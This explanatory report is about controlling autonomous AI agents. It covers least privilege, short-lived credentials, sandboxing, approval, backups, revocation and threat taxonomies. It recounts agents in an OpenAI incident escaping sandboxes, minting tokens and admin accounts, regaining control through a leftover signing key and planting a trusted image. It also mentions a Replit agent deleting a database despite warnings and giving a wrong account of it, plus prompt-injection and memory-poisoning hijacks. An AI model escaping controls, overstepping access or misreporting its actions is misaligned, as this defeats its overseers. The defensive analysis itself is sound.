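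Access tends to become more dangerous over time, even if nobody adds to it. The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owner reviews these permissions only when installing it, and other agents start relying on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

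Least privilege helps against every source of harm, but it cannot prevent harm that the job's permissions allow. An agent allowed to restart servers can restart all of them at the busiest hour. A limit of one restart every ten minutes would give staff time to notice. If the company split the job among several agents, a hostile ticket could still influence a proposed repair, but the agent that applies repairs could refuse any repair not on a short approved list.

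Sometimes the safest choice is not to use an agent. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, recommends "least agency", according to the security vendor Aikido. This means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. If a fixed script can delete logs older than 90 days, the maintenance agent does not need permission to delete logs.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

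If ten agents share a credential, the cloud provider's records may not show which one deleted a file, and cancelling the credential stops all ten. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a register of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent or key not on the register. This would block an unauthorised copy of the maintenance agent, unless the copy had the original's key.

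The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends. The maintenance agent might receive one that works on a single server for 15 minutes. It would be useless to anyone who found it in a file a month later. If PocketOS had followed this practice, the credential that its agent found in an unrelated file would probably have expired already.

Credential expiry does little to stop an agent from doing harm while its credential is valid, and a hijacked agent can ask for a new one. The program that issues credentials should therefore check which job each request belongs to. That program also needs strong protection. On 9 July, agents got OpenAI's package server, which issued access tokens, to give them anonymous tokens that lasted a year.

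### Isolation

The maintenance agent could run in a sandbox that connects only to the ticket system, the server controls and a few other approved addresses. A stranger who hijacked the agent could not then use it to send customer records to their own website. The six agencies also advise running agents where they cannot write to logs. This would have protected the firewall logs in all five histories.

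Isolation does not protect the systems an agent has to reach, and data can still leave by permitted routes. An attacker can use an agent's own tools to send data out in an email, a document or a customer record, according to the security firm Zenity, which has worked with the US non-profit MITRE on cataloguing such attacks. If the maintenance agent can reply to tickets, the stranger who filed one could receive customer records in the reply. Restricting replies to a few standard messages would close this route, though the replies would be less helpful to customers.

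### Approval, backups and revocation

The six agencies say that a system should hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. They also say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it might class the deletion as routine cleanup.

A reviewer can catch mistakes and hijackings only by seeing what the agent is about to do. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker plants a false memory in an AI assistant. Relying on that memory, the assistant tells a finance worker that a fraudulent payment meets company policy, and the worker approves it. The maintenance agent's harness should therefore show the reviewer the exact command and the files it affects, without relying on the model's summary. The person who requests an action should not approve it, or a malicious employee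 could approve their own request.

Backups protect against deletion whatever its cause, provided that the agent's credential cannot reach them and staff have practised restoring them. They also have to go back far enough. If the company keeps 30 daily copies and discovers that the agent has been corrupting orders for 45 days, every copy will contain corrupted orders. Keeping monthly copies for a year would preserve a clean one, but staff would have to reconstruct the later orders. Backups do not protect against data theft, and they create another copy that could be stolen.

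Revoking an agent's access quickly limits how long an attack can last. The company has to stop the agent, cancel its credentials, close any open sessions and remove any accounts it has created. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages.

Removing an agent's accounts is not enough if it can create more. The agents that regained control of the server on 19 July used a leftover signing key to issue themselves new credentials, so shutting them out would have required replacing the key. The company also needs a complete list of what it has to stop. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

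### Three layers and one shared fault

Suppose a narrow credential, a sandbox and a network filter each have a 10% chance of failing to stop the maintenance agent from leaking customer data. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a fault that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator password that controls them. The chance of a leak becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. That is about 51 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. The table shows what happens if the company adds a fourth layer, which also fails 10% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

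| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a 5% shared fault | 5.1% |
| A fourth layer that the same fault defeats | 5.0% |
| A fourth layer that the fault does not affect | 0.5% |

The calculation assumes that failures are accidental. An agent trying to escape will keep trying, so it is more likely to find a shared fault than it would be by chance.

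OpenAI's package server had a shared fault of this kind, which let agents get past both their separate sandboxes and the block on direct internet connections.

Agents could also have used the server to attack the test machines. In an attempt that began on 9 July, an agent made the server store an agent-controlled software image under the name of an image that the tests trusted. Any test machine that then started from the image with that name could have run the agents' code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

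The company with the maintenance agent probably has shared services too, such as its password store or the system that installs updates. It could find them by checking which accounts can switch off each safeguard. If the same cloud account can switch off all of them, the safeguards are not independent. Moving the backups to a second account with a different administrator would at least keep them safe if someone took over the first.

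### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes after the attack. According to its August report, technical controls now stop high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Some jobs can still use a service that supplies stored copies of internet content. High-risk code has to run inside a virtual machine, and the sandbox and the surrounding cluster have separate network limits. OpenAI designed these layers assuming that agents may take over a machine or service through an unknown flaw.

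In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to attack its own defences continuously and to find and stop every test of a given kind across the company. It was also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff did not respond to an alert, though this would not have helped on 27 June, when staff did respond.

OpenAI's preliminary finding is that attacks on outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with a commercial product's harness and standing instructions. This suggests that the same model can behave very differently in different surroundings. Improving the instructions also takes little work.

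The finding is much weaker evidence that the commercial products are safe. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so the hundredfold drop could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. At 0.5%, 10,000 agents would still produce about 50 attacks. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. OpenAI's report calls the product ChatGPT in one part and Codex in another. The test covered only ExploitGym.

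The general finding is plausible, because a single explicit rule cut GPT-6 Astra's attacks by a factor of 30 in AISI's tests. But instructions are a poor substitute for the other limits. An outsider hijacks an agent by getting it to ignore its instructions, and SaaStr's agent deleted a database despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

### How the official lists sort the threats

Several organisations have published lists of threats from agents. OWASP's list, published in December 2025 for people who build agents, contains ten risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, match most of these to real incidents, such as EchoLeak for "Agent Goal Hijack". The list also includes poisoned memory, forged messages between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next.

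The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, lists five classes of risk: privileges, design and configuration, the agent's behaviour, structure, and accountability. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out why something happened.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues attacks on AI systems. It lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as gaining access or stealing passwords. It also labels attack techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, which helps separate laboratory results from real attacks.

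The table shows where the five histories of the missing logs seem to fit. None of these organisations has classified this example, so the placements are judgements.

| History | OWASP | Six agencies | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake | No close match | Behaviour | No adversary |
| Stranger's ticket | Agent Goal Hijack | Behaviour, privilege | Initial Access, then Impact |
| Malicious employee | Tool Misuse | Behaviour, privilege | Impact |
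| Agent exceeds its task | Rogue Agents | Behaviour | No adversary |
| Tampered model | Agentic Supply Chain | Structural | AI Attack Staging, then Impact |

Every tactic in ATLAS describes what "the adversary" is trying to do, so an agent that makes mistakes or exceeds its task fits the framework only if an investigator treats it as the adversary. Doing so would be reasonable for the Hugging Face attack, but odd for an agent that clears the wrong folder.

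OWASP's "Rogue Agents" category is also confusing. Sotiropoulos defines these agents as compromised or malicious, but his example is the Replit agent that deleted SaaStr's database, which more likely had too much access and made a mistake. NIST's notice handles such cases better because it has a separate group for uncompromised models that still cause harm. But the notice is a request for information, so it does not include guidance for companies.

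The six agencies warned in May that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models might miss threats specific to agents. That gap is narrowing. MITRE (2026) reported the same month that one project had helped add or update more than 45 techniques, 10 defences and 20 case studies covering agents and language models. The October edition of ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of cyberattacks, includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and techniques that use AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). For attackers who run their own agents, ATT&CK is a better guide than OWASP's list, which mainly covers agents an organisation installs itself.

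### Responding to an incident

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third in cost-effectiveness. The six agencies say organisations should have and regularly test procedures for detecting a compromised agent, containing it and recovering. In separate advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says organisations may need a way to interrupt or halt an agent during a task.

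The plan should specify who can stop the maintenance agent. OpenAI is now specifying who decides whether to pause or resume work, isolate systems and warn other companies. Responders should revoke the agent's credentials and cut off its network access before asking it what happened, because its answer may be wrong, as the Replit agent's was. They should save its memory, settings and session records before anyone restarts it. The agencies warn that these records can be very large and repetitive, so staff should practise searching them before an incident.

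If the agent has found or used other organisations' credentials, those organisations need to know quickly so they can replace them. Someone also has to maintain the servers while the agent is off.

Restarting too early can undo the response, as it did when OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July and agents were back on the internet within a day. For investigations, the six agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding root causes across the whole system. It would suit a case like PocketOS, where the agent, the credential and the cloud provider's settings all contributed.

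### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

The main objection to these limits is that they remove the benefit of autonomy. The company installed the maintenance agent so nobody would have to get up at three in the morning to fix the checkout page. If the repair needs approval and the engineer arrives at nine, the page stays slow for six hours.

The six agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of this advice would rule out the maintenance agent, which works on live servers.

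That advice is probably too strict for this company, because an agent can have a lot of freedom without being able to do much damage. It could raise memory limits up to a fixed maximum at any hour without asking. Instead of deleting files, it could move them to a holding area, and a script could delete them a week later. Only the few actions a day that nobody can reverse would have to wait for an engineer. The agencies themselves recommend giving an agent little access at first and extending it as the agent proves reliable.

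This reply is weaker for emergencies, because the company cannot list every repair in advance. An unusual fault may require a permission the agent lacks, and an engineer would have to wake up to grant it. If that happened every week, the agent's standing permissions would be too narrow.

There is little evidence on how much work these limits prevent, and the agencies give no figures. The experiments on injection filters and memory-file locks showed that some defences block legitimate work, but they did not measure how much work a company loses by restricting credentials or requiring approval.

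Loose limits can also lead to losses. After the attack, OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster and stop all training and use of the research model. The maintenance agent's owner could roughly compare such losses with the cost of tighter limits. If an irreversible deletion costs $500,000, as in the earlier invented example, limits that cost $50,000 a year in lost work break even if they prevent one such deletion every ten years.
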